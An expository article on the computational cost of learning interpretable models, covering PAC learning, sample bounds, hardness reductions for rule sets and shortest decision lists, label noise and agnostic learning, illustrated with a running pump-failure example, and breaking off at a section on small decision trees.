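# The computational cost of learning interpretable models

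## How a demand for interpretability changes a learning problem

An interpretable model is a predictive model that a person can read and check, such as a few if-then rules, a small decision tree, or a score that adds up a handful of numbers. People ask for such models when predictions feed into medical, judicial or financial decisions. An algorithm has to find the model in data, and the required form affects how hard that search is. Some forms add almost no computation, while others turn a problem that a laptop finishes in seconds into one for which nobody knows an algorithm that is fast on every dataset. Most proofs of these results come from computational learning theory, the part of computer science that studies which patterns an algorithm can learn from examples with a feasible amount of computing.

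A firm keeps records on several hundred pumps. Each record holds 20 yes/no readings (hot, noisy, old, recently serviced and so on) and a label saying whether the pump failed within the month. An engineer wants a model she can read. If she asks for a single "and" rule, such as "hot and not serviced", that agrees with every record, one pass over the records is enough to find one or prove that none exists. If she instead accepts up to three such rules, with a pump flagged whenever at least one of them applies (a 3-term DNF formula), the task becomes NP-hard. This means it is at least as hard as satisfiability and thousands of other problems for which no polynomial-time algorithm (one whose running time stays below a fixed power of the input size) is known.

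NP-hardness concerns the worst case as tables grow, so the problem may well be easy for any particular table of pumps. But learning an interpretable model can also be slow in practice. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a comparison of interpretable models, found that GOSDT, an algorithm that looks for sparse decision trees, produced much sparser trees than ordinary tree learners but took up to a hundred times as long.

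### What counts as learning

The usual framework goes back to *A Theory of the Learnable* (Valiant, 1984). An unknown function, the target, labels the data. For the pumps, the target is the rule that separates those that fail from those that don't. The learner receives inputs drawn independently from some probability distribution, each with the target's label, and outputs a model called the hypothesis. The hypothesis's error is the probability that its label differs from the target's on an input drawn from the same distribution. An algorithm does PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning if, for any ε and δ the user sets, it has probability at least 1 − δ of outputting a hypothesis with error at most ε.

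Both allowances are necessary. A type of pump that occurs once in ten thousand may never appear in the records, so some small error is unavoidable. An unlucky sample might also contain only pumps from one bad factory, so no guarantee can hold with certainty. The basic model is otherwise very strict. It is distribution-free, meaning that the algorithm must succeed for every distribution of inputs without being given that distribution in advance. A learning problem counts as tractable here if an algorithm solves it in time polynomial in the number of features, the size of the simplest fitting model and 1/ε.

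There is one further condition, which matters a good deal for interpretability. The learner must know something about the target in advance, because labels that follow no pattern teach nothing about the next label. So the theory fixes a class of possible targets, say all "and" rules. In proper learning the hypothesis must have the same form as the target is promised to have. In improper learning it may have any form that a computer can evaluate quickly. (Without that last proviso a learner could output the raw data with an instruction to search through it later, and so put off all its work until prediction time.)

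Valiant's original definition was proper, meaning that the learned program had to belong to the same class as the target. He remarked that DNF formulas, an "or" of any number of "and" rules, seem "particularly easy for humans to comprehend", and he expected that any practical learning system would have to allow for them. *Recent Results on Boolean Concept Learning*, by Kearns, Li and colleagues, gives the general version, with one class for the target and another for the output.

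### Promises and output requirements

With two classes in play, "the model should be simple" can mean two different things.

A demand for interpretability can be a promise about the target, for example that the pattern in the data is a single "and" rule or depends on only five features. Such a promise never makes learning harder, provided that the permitted outputs stay the same, because an algorithm that learns every target in a large class also learns every target in any smaller class within it.

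A demand for interpretability can also be a requirement on the output, such as that the hypothesis must be a single "and" rule or use only five features, whatever the data look like. Such a requirement can make the computation harder but never easier, since it only removes answers that would otherwise have been acceptable. Kearns and colleagues observe that a larger class of targets makes the task harder and that, for a fixed class of targets, a larger class of outputs makes it easier.

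Proper learning uses the same class for what the learner may output and what the data may follow, so relaxing the demand on the output can make the problem harder. When the engineer allowed three rules instead of one, her problem became harder because she also gave up the promise that a single rule fits the data, which might now follow any set of three. Had she kept that promise, the old algorithm would still have worked. Enlarging the class further can make the problem easy again. Every set of three "and" rules can be rewritten as a long "and" of clauses, each an "or" of at most three conditions, and the class of all such formulas is properly learnable in polynomial time.

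A proof that proper learning is hard shows that the demand for a readable form causes the difficulty only if improper learning is easy. If improper learning is also hard, the pattern itself is hard to learn, and giving up on interpretability would not make it easy.

### Interpretability as a restriction

Interpretability has no agreed definition, and nothing so far has required one. *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy, 2020) deliberately leaves the term undefined. It starts from the set H of hypotheses that a learner would consider if interpretability were not required. Someone then judges each member of H interpretable or not, and those judged interpretable form a subset H_I. Enforcing interpretability means choosing the hypothesis with the fewest training errors from H_I instead of from H. H_I might contain the decision trees below a certain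 depth, or the neural networks with no hidden layer. It could also contain the image classifiers for which a panel of people finds the highlighted regions sensible, even though nobody could write down that set.

The members of H are representations, not functions. Three "and" rules and the same rules rewritten as a long list of clauses give identical predictions on every pump, but H_I can contain one without the other. A purely statistical account would miss this distinction because both representations have the same accuracy. They differ in how easily a reader can follow them and how easily an algorithm can find them.

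Dziugaite and colleagues split the error of a learned model into three parts: the smallest training error that any permitted hypothesis achieves, the extra training error left because the algorithm ran out of computing time, and the gap between training error and true error. Restricting H to its interpretable subset H_I can't lower the best achievable training error, but it also can't raise the worst possible gap between training and true error, because H_I contains fewer hypotheses. Accuracy can therefore rise or fall, and the mathematics doesn't support the general claim that interpretable models must predict worse. The computational difficulty appears in the second part, the extra training error. For example, H_I may contain a perfect three-rule model that no fast algorithm can find, even though the restriction sacrifices no accuracy in principle.

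The model has limits, most of them stated in the paper. It treats interpretability as a yes-or-no property, so it cannot represent two readers who disagree about the same tree. The judgement may depend on the task, the audience or held-out data, but not on the training sample. This excludes an analyst who looks at the fitted model first and then decides that it is readable enough. The judgement also applies to whole models, whereas a person refused a loan usually wants a reason for one decision. Explaining a finished model is a separate problem with its own computational demands.

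The yes-or-no judgement seems the least damaging of these for questions about computation, because one can replace it with a series of nested subsets (at most three rules, at most four, at most five) and ask how the amount of computation changes from one to the next.

### Enough data, too many candidates

A learner can run short of examples or of computing time, and the two shortages have little to do with each other. For a finite set H of possible hypotheses, a bound due to Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth gives a number of examples that always suffices:

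m = (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ))

With that many examples, any hypothesis in H that agrees with all of them has error at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. For the proof, a hypothesis is bad if its error exceeds ε. A bad hypothesis agrees with one random example with probability below 1 − ε, and with m independent examples with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad hypotheses, so the chance that at least one of them agrees with all m examples is at most |H|e^(−εm). Setting this equal to δ and solving for m gives the formula.

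An "and" rule over the 20 pump readings can require, forbid or ignore each reading, so |H| = 3^20, or about 3.5 billion. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, ln|H| is about 21.97 and ln(1/δ) is about 3.00, so m is 250. A few hundred records are enough to find a good rule among billions because m depends only on the logarithm of |H|. Allowing three rules raises the number of candidates to at most 3^60, about 4 × 10^28, but raises the number of examples only to about 690.

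The three-rule demand is hard to meet because of the computation it requires, not the data. The bound applies to a hypothesis that fits the examples, but the learner still has to find one. An ordinary computer can still try all 3.5 billion single rules. With 100 readings, there are about 5 × 10^47, too many to try, although the required sample grows only to about 1,130 records. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025) makes the general point that brute-force search can learn any finite class from few examples, but fitting hypotheses "may be hard to come by".

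An improper learner can avoid a hard search by using a richer form of output, but it may need more examples because a larger H increases ln|H| in the formula. When H is infinite, as it is for rules with real-valued weights, the VC dimension replaces ln|H|. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs that the hypotheses can label in every possible way. For linear rules over n features, it is n + 1.

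For a single "and" rule there is no need to search at all. The elimination algorithm, which Valiant already had in essence, starts from the strictest rule imaginable and deletes conditions that the data refute. Five pumps and four readings are enough to watch it work:

| Pump | Hot | Noisy | Old | Serviced | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| B | yes | no | no | no | yes |
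| C | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| D | no | yes | no | no | no |
| E | yes | no | yes | no | yes |

The initial rule contains all eight conditions: hot, not hot, noisy, not noisy, old, not old, serviced and not serviced. No pump can satisfy it. Pump A failed, so the true rule must hold for A and can't include any condition that is false for A. The algorithm therefore removes "not hot", "not noisy", "old" and "serviced", which leaves "hot and noisy and not old and not serviced". It then removes "noisy" because pump B failed without being noisy, and "not old" because pump E failed although it was old. The final rule is "hot and not serviced". The algorithm never used pumps C and D, but the rule classifies them correctly because C had been serviced and D was not hot.

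The algorithm deletes a condition only when it has proof that the true rule lacks it. The output therefore keeps every condition of the true rule and is always at least as strict, so it may miss failures but never raises a false alarm. Without pump E in the table, the output would have kept "not old" and been wrong only about hot, old, unserviced pumps. A sample of 250 almost certainly contains such a pump if they are common, and the mistake hardly matters if they are rare.

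The procedure outputs the strictest "and" rule that covers all the failures. If this rule flags a pump that did not fail, then by the same reasoning every other candidate that covers the failures flags it too, so the engineer has proof that no "and" rule fits. For 250 records and 20 readings, the procedure takes at most 10,000 checks of one condition against one record.

### Two kinds of hardness

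Every proof that a learning problem is intractable depends on an unproved assumption. If P equalled NP, every problem in NP would have a polynomial-time algorithm. Finding a hypothesis that fits the data would then be easy for any reasonable class, and by the sample bound, so would learning. The proofs differ in their assumptions and in what they rule out.

Pitt and Valiant (1988), in *Computational limitations on learning from examples*, gave the early proofs that rule out efficient learners whose hypotheses must take a particular form. They translate an NP-hard puzzle into a table of labelled examples, so that some hypothesis of the required form fits the table if and only if the puzzle has a solution. They then run the supposed learner on random draws from the table, with the allowed error ε set below one divided by the number of rows, so that a hypothesis within this error can't be wrong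 on even a single row. If the puzzle has a solution, the learner will probably produce a hypothesis that fits the whole table, and if it has none, the learner can't. Checking the output therefore solves the puzzle. Because the draws are random, such a learner can't exist unless NP = RP, which would mean that fast randomised algorithms solve NP-hard problems and would surprise almost everyone. The argument depends on the required form, so it doesn't rule out a learner that outputs hypotheses in some other form.

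The other kind of proof rules out every usable output at once, but it needs the stronger assumption that certain problems are hard on typical instances and not just on the worst ones. Cryptography relies on such assumptions, and Valiant saw their connection to learning in 1984. Suppose there is a family of easily computed functions that no fast algorithm can tell apart from random labelling. A fast learner for the family could tell them apart, because its hypothesis would beat a coin toss on fresh examples labelled by a function from the family, and no hypothesis can do that on random labels. So no fast learner can exist. If the family has one function for each secret key of n bits, it has 2^n members and ln|H| is only about 0.7n, so a modest sample contains all the information needed to learn the function, but no fast algorithm can extract it.

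Kearns and Valiant later found a version that uses public-key encryption. Anyone can encrypt messages with a public key, so an eavesdropper can produce any number of pairs of coded and original messages, which are correctly labelled examples of the decryption function. If that function were learnable in any form, the eavesdropper could break the code.

These proofs apply to increasingly simple patterns, but their assumptions are worth checking before anyone relies on them. Servedio recounts that in 2014 Daniely, Linial and Shalev-Shwartz proposed a new average-case assumption and derived from it that even quite small DNF formulas are hard to learn. Others soon showed that the assumption was false. Using the same approach, researchers rebuilt many of the results on more standard assumptions about random satisfiability problems. Still, a hardness result that holds unless NP = RP is safer than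 one that assumes random formulas of a certain type are hard to refute.

If a proof shows only that learning is hard when the output must take one particular form, someone who wants a readable model can still try a different readable form, or settle for an unreadable model that predicts well. If the proof covers every form of output, they have to change the problem, either by assuming more about the target or by giving the learner better conditions.

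### Circumstances that move the boundary

Up to now the distribution has been arbitrary, the examples random and the labels correct. Changing any of these can change the verdict.

The distribution matters because the distribution-free model allows features to be related in any way, however awkward. Suppose the target is a DNF formula in which no feature appears more than once. Kearns and colleagues report that this restriction makes learning no easier when the distribution is unrestricted. Any DNF formula can be converted to this form by adding copies of each column to the table and letting each repeated use of a feature refer to a different copy, so a learner for the restricted class would learn all DNF formulas. The conversion fails under the uniform distribution, where every combination of feature values is equally likely, because columns are then independent and cannot be copies of each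 other. Under that distribution, the restricted class is learnable in polynomial time. Real data are never uniform, so the guarantee for such an algorithm may not apply to the table at hand.

A learner may also be able to make queries, choosing an input and asking for the target's value on it. To learn an "and" rule, the learner can take one pump that failed and change its 20 readings one at a time, asking after each change whether the altered pump would fail. The readings whose change flips the answer are precisely those in the rule. One failed pump and 20 queries therefore give the exact rule, whereas 250 random examples gave only an approximate one. Valiant imagined that a human expert or a database of past observations would answer the queries, but both may lack an answer for an unusual pump, such as one that is new, cold and very loud. If the target is a trained model that can be run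 on any input, queries are easy to answer.

Label noise is the biggest obstacle in the easy cases. A single cold pump wrongly recorded as a failure makes the elimination algorithm delete "hot" from its rule, and the algorithm never restores it. If each label is flipped independently with some probability below one half, an efficient algorithm by Angluin and Laird can still learn "and" rules. Agnostic learning drops the assumption that some simple model fits the labels perfectly, and requires the learner to come within ε of the error of the best one. This is more realistic for most real tables, since pumps also fail for reasons that nobody recorded, but it makes the engineer's original request intractable. Servedio reports that if P ≠ NP, then even when some "and" rule is right on 99 percent of the records, no polynomial-time algorithm is guaranteed to find one that is right on 51 percent.

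## Rule sets and rule lists

Rule sets and rule lists both consist of a few if-then rules with a handful of conditions each. In a rule set, the order of the rules doesn't matter, and the model flags a pump if at least one of them applies. The three-rule DNF formula that the engineer wanted is a rule set. In a rule list, usually called a decision list, the rules have a fixed order, and the prediction comes from the first one that applies. Neither format seems much easier to read than the other, but they can differ greatly in how hard they are to learn. If each rule in a list tests a single condition, a short greedy procedure finds a list that fits the table or proves that none exists. No polynomial-time algorithm can do the same for a set of three rules unless P = NP.

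### Three rules and three colours

The proof for rule sets uses a standard NP-hard problem, deciding whether a graph has a 3-colouring. A graph consists of points, called vertices, and edges that each join two of them. A 3-colouring gives every vertex one of three colours so that no edge joins two vertices of the same colour. Pitt and Valiant convert the graph into a table of labelled examples. Some set of three "and" rules fits the table if and only if the graph has a 3-colouring.

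The table has one feature per vertex, with value 1 or 0. Every vertex supplies a positive example, which has 0 for that vertex's own feature and 1 for all the others. Every edge supplies a negative example, which has 0 for the two vertices it joins and 1 for all the others. A triangle gives this table:

| Source of the row | x1 | x2 | x3 | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertex 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | positive |
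| Vertex 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | positive |
| Vertex 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | positive |
| Edge 1–2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | negative |
| Edge 1–3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | negative |
| Edge 2–3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | negative |

The triangle can be coloured with vertex 1 red, vertex 2 green and vertex 3 blue. Each colour yields one rule, which requires a 1 for every vertex that does not have that colour. The red rule is "x2 and x3", the green rule is "x1 and x3" and the blue rule is "x1 and x2". Every positive example satisfies the rule for its vertex's colour. No negative example satisfies any rule, because every rule requires two 1s and each negative example has only one. So three rules fit the triangle's table.

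The recipe works for any 3-colouring of any graph. The example for a red vertex has its only 0 at a feature that the red rule doesn't include, so it satisfies the red rule. The example for an edge has two 0s, and it could satisfy the red rule only if the rule included neither of those features. Both ends of the edge would then be red, which a valid colouring doesn't allow.

In the complete graph with four vertices, every pair of vertices has an edge, so all four need different colours. Its table has four positive examples (0111, 1011, 1101 and 1110) and six negative ones, the rows with two 0s and two 1s. No set of three rules fits this table, because one rule would have to cover two of the positive examples, say 0111 and 1011. These differ in the first and second features, so the rule can't mention either feature. Both have 1s in the remaining places, so the rule can't require a 0 there.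 The rule therefore also covers 0011, which is the negative example for the edge between vertices 1 and 2.

The same argument completes the proof for all graphs. If three rules fit a graph's table, each vertex can be given the colour of a rule that covers its example. If both ends of an edge had the same colour, that colour's rule would also cover the edge's negative example. A graph with n vertices and m edges produces n + m rows, so a proper learner with ε set below 1/(n + m) would decide whether the graph has a 3-colouring.

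The problem is already hard with two rules. Graph colouring with two colours is easy, so Pitt and Valiant use a generalisation in which each constraint is a set of any number of vertices that must not all have the same colour. This version is NP-hard even with two colours. The table is built as before, with a 0 for each vertex in the constraint.

Allowing a learner more rules than the pattern needs helps surprisingly little in the worst case. Servedio lists a result for targets that consist of only two rules. Unless NP = RP, for any constant k, no polynomial-time learner that outputs at most k rules can guarantee accuracy 1/2 + 1/k on these targets. With k = 100, for example, a polynomial-time learner may use 100 rules and still cannot guarantee 51 percent accuracy.

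Searching for one rule at a time does not avoid the difficulty. A natural heuristic picks the rule that covers the most failures without a false alarm, removes those failures and repeats. In the colouring table, a rule without false alarms covers the examples of a group of vertices with no edges among them. The best first rule corresponds to the largest such group in the graph, and finding that group is a standard NP-hard problem. Pitt and Valiant also show that learning rules of thumb, which need to account for only some of the positive examples, can be intractable.

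### The same patterns written as clauses

The colouring argument depends on the output having the form of three rules. Suppose a pump fails if it is "hot and not serviced", or "noisy and old", or "leaking". Pick one condition from each rule and join the three with "or". If some rule holds for a pump, every such clause contains a true condition. If no rule holds, picking a false condition from each rule gives a clause that is false. The rule set is therefore equivalent to the "and" of all the clauses, of which there are 2 × 2 × 1 = 4:

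- hot or noisy or leaking
- hot or old or leaking
- not serviced or noisy or leaking
- not serviced or old or leaking

With n readings there are 2n conditions and (2n)^3 ways to pick three of them, or 64,000 for n = 20. The learner treats each clause as a derived feature of a pump and runs the elimination algorithm from the previous section on these features. It starts with the "and" of all the clauses and deletes every clause that some failed pump violates. Many of the 64,000 are the same clause in a different order, and at most 10,700 are distinct, so the computation is small.

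This doesn't contradict the colouring proof. On the table for the complete graph with four vertices, elimination keeps six clauses, such as "x1 or x2" and "x1 or x3", one for every pair of vertices. Each positive example has only one 0 and satisfies them all, while each negative example has two 0s and violates one. Clauses of this kind fit the table of every graph, so the learner's success doesn't show whether the graph has a 3-colouring. Kearns and Valiant describe the same gap for sets of two rules in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*. The problem is NP-hard when the output must consist of two rules, but can be solved in polynomial time without that restriction.

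The larger output class can require much more data. An "and" over 10,700 possible clauses gives ln|H| of about 7,400, so the sample bound rises from about 690 records to about 74,000 at the same ε and δ. This bound is a worst-case guarantee, and a real table may need far fewer records.

The person who reads the model loses more. With a rule set, one short rule explains why the model flagged a pump. A pump that the clause model flags has satisfied every clause, so the explanation is the entire list. Only pumps that the model does not flag have short explanations, since one violated clause is enough for each. The list can also be long. Three rules with five conditions each, none shared, become 125 clauses, and elimination also keeps any other clause that the sample happened not to refute. Dziugaite and colleagues, who use this example to illustrate the computational cost of interpretability,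 call the result "arguably less interpretable", which seems to understate the loss for a list of that length. A fast program that turned the clauses back into three rules with about the same accuracy could be combined with the clause learner to make a fast proper learner, so no such program exists unless NP = RP.

### Larger rule sets

For k rules, the same construction uses clauses of k conditions and takes time n^O(k), which is polynomial for each fixed k but grows quickly with k. With 100 readings, three rules lead to 8 million derived features and six rules to about 6 × 10^13. Servedio notes that four decades after Valiant's paper, n^O(k) is still the best known running time for constant k. Blum and Rudich found a faster algorithm that uses queries. It learns k rules in time polynomial in n and 2^k, which stays polynomial in n while k is at most proportional to log n.

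When the number of rules s can grow with n, the fastest known distribution-free algorithm is due to Klivans and Servedio. It runs in time 2^Õ(n^(1/3) log s), where the tilde hides logarithmic factors. The method writes the rule set as the sign of a polynomial. For the pump example this is easy, because a pump fails exactly when

hot·(1 − serviced) + noisy·old + leaking − 1 ≥ 0

with each reading equal to 1 or 0. The degree here is only 2, but written this way it equals the length of the longest rule, which can be n. Klivans and Servedio proved that some other polynomial always works, with degree of order n^(1/3) log s, however long the rules are. The learner then makes every product of up to that many readings into a derived feature and finds the weights by linear programming. What comes out is a weighted sum over an enormous number of products, which no person could read.

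This approach can't be improved much. Minsky and Papert had already described a set of n^(1/3) rules for which every such polynomial needs degree of order n^(1/3). *When Hardness of Approximation Meets Hardness of Learning* (2020) adds a lower bound of 2^Ω(n^(1/3)) on the running time of a restricted family of algorithms. An algorithm outside that family could still be faster, but Servedio's 2025 survey lists none.

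There is also evidence that no algorithm can be fast, whatever form its output takes. *From average case complexity to improper learning complexity* (2013) gave a very strong theorem of this kind, that learning is hard as soon as the number of rules grows with n, however slowly, but it relied on the assumption about random satisfiability problems that later turned out to be false. Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz (2014), in *Complexity theoretic limitations on learning DNF's*, rebuilt the result on a more standard assumption. A K-SAT formula is a collection of constraints on n yes/no variables, each constraint an "or" of K conditions. If the constraints are random and numerous enough, almost certainly no assignment satisfies them all. An algorithm that refutes random formulas must recognise most of these formulas as unsatisfiable, and must never call a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable. The best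 known algorithms need roughly n^(K/2) constraints to do this. Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz assume that no fixed power of n is enough for every K. In support, they cite proofs that a large family of standard satisfiability algorithms takes exponential time when there are slightly fewer than n^(K/2) constraints.

Their reduction turns each constraint into an example. If the formula is satisfiable, a rule set of modest size labels all the examples correctly, and a learner will find a hypothesis that fits. If the formula is random, the labels behave like coin tosses. A learner that reads only polynomially many examples can produce only a limited number of different hypotheses, and if the full set of examples is large enough, each hypothesis is very likely to be wrong on at least a quarter of it. Checking how well the learner's output fits would therefore distinguish satisfiable formulas from random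 ones. Under the assumption, then, no efficient algorithm can learn rule sets whose number of rules grows faster than log n, even to an accuracy of 1/2 + 1/n^c, for any constant c.

Daniely and Vardi later recovered the stronger statement, that learning is hard for any growing number of rules, under a slightly different assumption. If that assumption is right, the problem is tractable only when the number of rules is fixed, and the n^O(k) algorithm already covers every such case.

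Servedio reports a theorem by Vitaly Feldman about learners that can request the label of any input. Unless NP = RP, no such learner can run in polynomial time and output a DNF formula (a set of rules) for every DNF target.

The distribution of inputs matters more. If all combinations of readings are equally likely, a rule with t conditions applies to a fraction 2^(−t) of the inputs. A rule with 20 conditions applies to about one input in a million, so the learner can ignore it. Verbeurgt used the fact that only rules up to roughly logarithmic length matter to learn polynomially many rules in quasi-polynomial time, n^O(log(n/ε)). If the learner can also make queries, Jackson's algorithm needs only polynomial time. Neither method applies under an arbitrary distribution, where a rule with 20 conditions may account for half of all failures.

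### Rule lists and the greedy algorithm

Decision lists come from Rivest (1987), in *Learning Decision Lists*, who describes them as a general pattern with exceptions. The exceptions come first and the more general rules later, with a default at the end. The simplest kind tests one condition per rule. Six pumps are enough to show how an algorithm finds such a list:

| Pump | Leaking | Serviced | Hot | Noisy | Failed |
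|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Q | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| R | no | no | yes | no | yes |
| S | no | no | no | yes | no |
| T | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| U | no | yes | no | no | no |

The algorithm looks for a condition under which all the matching pumps have the same label. At the start only "leaking" qualifies, since P and T both failed. The first rule is therefore "if leaking, failure", and the algorithm removes P and T from the table. Among the other four pumps, "serviced" matches Q and U, neither of which failed, so the second rule can be "if serviced, no failure". That leaves R, which is hot and failed, and S, which is cold and did not. The finished list is:

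1. If leaking, failure.
2. Otherwise, if serviced, no failure.
3. Otherwise, if hot, failure.
4. Otherwise, no failure.

At the second step the algorithm could also have chosen "noisy" or "not hot", because each matched only pumps that had not failed. It never has to reconsider such a choice. If some list L fits the whole table, L also fits the rows left at any stage. The first rule in L that applies to any of these rows determines the label of every remaining row that meets its condition, because no earlier rule applies to them. Since L is correct, all those rows have the same label in the table. The algorithm can therefore use that condition for its next rule, whatever it chose before. If rows remain but no condition is available, no list fits the table.

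In a rule set, choosing a rule that covers the wrong group of failures can make it impossible to cover the others with the number of rules still allowed. A rule list has no limit on the number of rules here, and removing rows can only make the rest of the table easier to fit. Each rule also has few candidates, since 20 readings give only 40 conditions, compared with 3.5 billion "and" rules.

Different choices of rules lead to lists that agree on the table but disagree elsewhere. If the second rule had been "if noisy, no failure", a hot, noisy pump that is neither leaking nor serviced would get the opposite prediction. The sample bound limits the effect of these disagreements. For 20 readings, the natural log of the number of distinct lists, ln|H|, is at most about 75, so about 780 records are enough for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, only slightly more than for three "and" rules.

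For rules that test up to k conditions at once, Rivest's method treats every "and" of at most k conditions as a derived feature. With 20 readings and k = 2, there are at most 820 such features. The resulting class contains every "or" of "and" rules with at most k conditions each, every "and" of "or" clauses with at most k conditions each, and every decision tree of depth k. Rivest proved that the class also contains functions of neither of the first two kinds. Kohavi and Benson (1993), in *Research Note on Decision Lists*, found a false claim in that proof and proved a stronger theorem that implies his result.

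The engineer's three-rule patterns are in the class too, because each has an equivalent set of three-condition clauses. In list form, the clause "hot or noisy or leaking" becomes the rule "if not hot, not noisy and not leaking, no failure". Four such rules, followed by "otherwise, failure", reproduce the earlier pattern exactly. She can therefore efficiently learn a model whose rules have three conditions each, as long as she accepts an ordered list of any length.

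Order also makes rule lists harder to interpret. In the list for the six pumps, "if hot, failure" is true only of pumps that are neither leaking nor serviced. Pump Q was hot and did not fail. To check the tenth rule of a list against experience, a reader has to keep the previous nine in mind, whereas each rule in a rule set can be checked by itself. This is easy with a list of four rules, but a list of forty may be harder to use than it looks.

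### The shortest list

The greedy algorithm finds a list, but not necessarily a short one. For example, a plant might have four failed pumps, one sound pump and six alarms. Alarms 1 to 4 each rang for a different failed pump, alarm 5 rang for the first two failed pumps, and alarm 6 rang for the last two. No alarm rang for the sound pump. If the algorithm tries the alarms in numerical order, it writes four rules before the default. The list "If alarm 5, failure; otherwise, if alarm 6, failure; otherwise, no failure" needs only two. With more failed pumps in the same layout, the greedy list gets longer, while the shortest list still has two rules.

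Hancock, Jiang, Li and Tromp (1996) showed that finding short decision lists is hard. For lists that test one condition at a time, the alarm example suggests a proof based on the set cover problem, which is to choose as few sets as possible from a collection so that together they contain every element. Pitt and Valiant mention earlier proofs that use set cover to show that finding the smallest single "or" that fits the data is NP-hard. The same kind of table works for lists. Each element becomes a failed pump, each set becomes an alarm that rang for the pumps in it, and the table includes one sound pump for which no alarm rang.

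Any cover with c sets gives a list with c rules, one for each chosen alarm, followed by the default "otherwise, no failure". Conversely, take any list that fits the table. The sound pump set off no alarm, so each rule it passes must require that some alarm rang. The first rule that applies to it must predict no failure. If that rule is the default, every failed pump must have set off one of the alarms tested earlier, so those alarms form a cover. If it is instead a rule of the form "alarm 6 silent, no failure", every failed pump that reaches it must have set off alarm 6, so adding alarm 6 to the alarms tested earlier completes the cover. Either way, the list has at least as many rules as the smallest cover has sets.

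The shortest list therefore has the same length as the smallest cover, so finding it is NP-hard. Approximating the shortest list within any constant factor is also NP-hard, because the same is true of set cover. A learner guaranteed to output the shortest list, or one at most ten times as long, would solve the covering problem exactly or to within the same factor when run on the table with ε below one divided by the number of rows. This worst case also applies to programs that search for optimal rule lists on real data.

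### Wrong labels

Both easy algorithms, elimination and Rivest's greedy procedure, rely on every label being correct. Suppose the records wrongly show pump U as a failure. The greedy procedure still finds a list that fits the six pumps, but the list flags every pump that is leaking or quiet, so one wrong label has made it treat quiet running as a sign of failure.

A learner can handle random label errors if each label flips with the same probability η below one half. In a group of pumps where a fraction p failed, the expected fraction of recorded failures is η + (1 − 2η)p. With η = 0.1, a group with no failures has about 10 percent recorded failures, and a group that failed entirely has about 90 percent. The learner can therefore choose rules by these proportions instead of requiring a rule to fit every row. Kearns generalized this idea into the statistical query model, in which the learner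 receives only estimated proportions and never individual examples. Any class that is efficiently learnable in this model is also efficiently learnable with random label noise, including "and" rules, decision lists and linear thresholds, although the running time grows as η approaches one half.

Agnostic learning makes no such assumption about which labels are wrong, and it is already intractable for "and" rules when the output must be an "and" rule too. A richer output form solved the problem for three rules, but *Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces is Hard* (Feldman, Guruswami and colleagues, 2010) shows that it doesn't help here, even if the learner may output any linear threshold. A linear threshold gives each reading a weight and predicts failure when the weighted sum reaches some cutoff. For every constant ε > 0, it is NP-hard to find a linear threshold that is right on a fraction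 1/2 + ε of the examples, even when some "and" rule is right on a fraction 1 − ε. Always predicting the more common label achieves one half, so guaranteeing even slightly better accuracy than this trivial model is intractable.

Linear thresholds include every "and" rule and every decision list with one condition per rule. For example, the list for the six pumps predicts failure exactly when 4·leaking − 2·serviced + hot ≥ 1. The theorem therefore covers a learner that looks for a noisy "and" rule and outputs a rule list. It also applies to the perceptron, linear support vector machines, and any other method that outputs a linear threshold over the original readings.

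The proof starts from a puzzle called Label Cover. Its input is a network in which each edge joins k vertices, and the task is to label the vertices so that the labels match along as many edges as possible. The table for this puzzle has one feature for each vertex-label pair, and a labelling corresponds to an "or" with one feature per vertex. (Swapping 0 with 1 everywhere turns the "or" into an "and".) For each edge, Feldman and colleagues generate examples from two distributions over strings of k bits. Strings from the negative distribution are nearly always all 0s, and strings from the positive one nearly always contain at least one 1, so the "or" for a good labelling classifies almost every example correctly.

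The two distributions nevertheless have the same average for every bit and for every product of up to four bits. This is possible because the rare exceptions among the negative examples contain many 1s. A linear threshold depends only on a weighted sum. If its weight is spread over many features, the sum has almost the same distribution for positive and negative examples, much as the central limit theorem would suggest, and the threshold does no better than chance. A threshold that beats chance must therefore concentrate its weight on a few features. Those features give candidate labels for the vertices, and labels chosen from these candidates match on a substantial share of the edges, so finding such a threshold would solve an NP-hard problem.

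This theorem does not cover learners that output models richer than linear thresholds, but they face another obstacle. Suppose the true pattern is a set of s rules and half of all pumps fail. Each rule is correct about every sound pump, and at least one rule covers at least 1/s of the failures. That rule alone is right with probability at least 1/2 + 1/(2s). An agnostic learner for "and" rules with ε = 1/(4s) would therefore output a model that beats chance by at least 1/(4s). Boosting, which combines many slightly accurate models into one accurate model, would then learn the whole rule set. An efficient agnostic learner for single "and" rules, whatever the form of its output, would therefore make DNF formulas efficiently learnable. Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz show that this is impossible if random K-SAT formulas are as hard to refute as they assume.

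Kalai and colleagues found a distribution-free algorithm for the agnostic problem. With an earlier bound by Buhrman and colleagues on the degree a polynomial needs to approximate a single "or", the algorithm runs in time n^O(√(n log(1/ε))). This is well below exponential, but the algorithm again outputs the sign of a polynomial with very many terms, even though the best simple model is a single "and" rule.

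## Small decision trees

A decision tree begins with a question about one feature, and each answer leads to another question or to a prediction. A rule list with one condition per rule is a tree in which at least one answer to every question leads straight to a prediction. If no two rows of a table have the same features but different labels, some tree fits the table, because a tree can give each distinct row its own path. Such a tree can be too large to read, so anyone who wants a readable tree has to limit its size, and that limit makes it hard to find one that fits.

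### Two problems with one name

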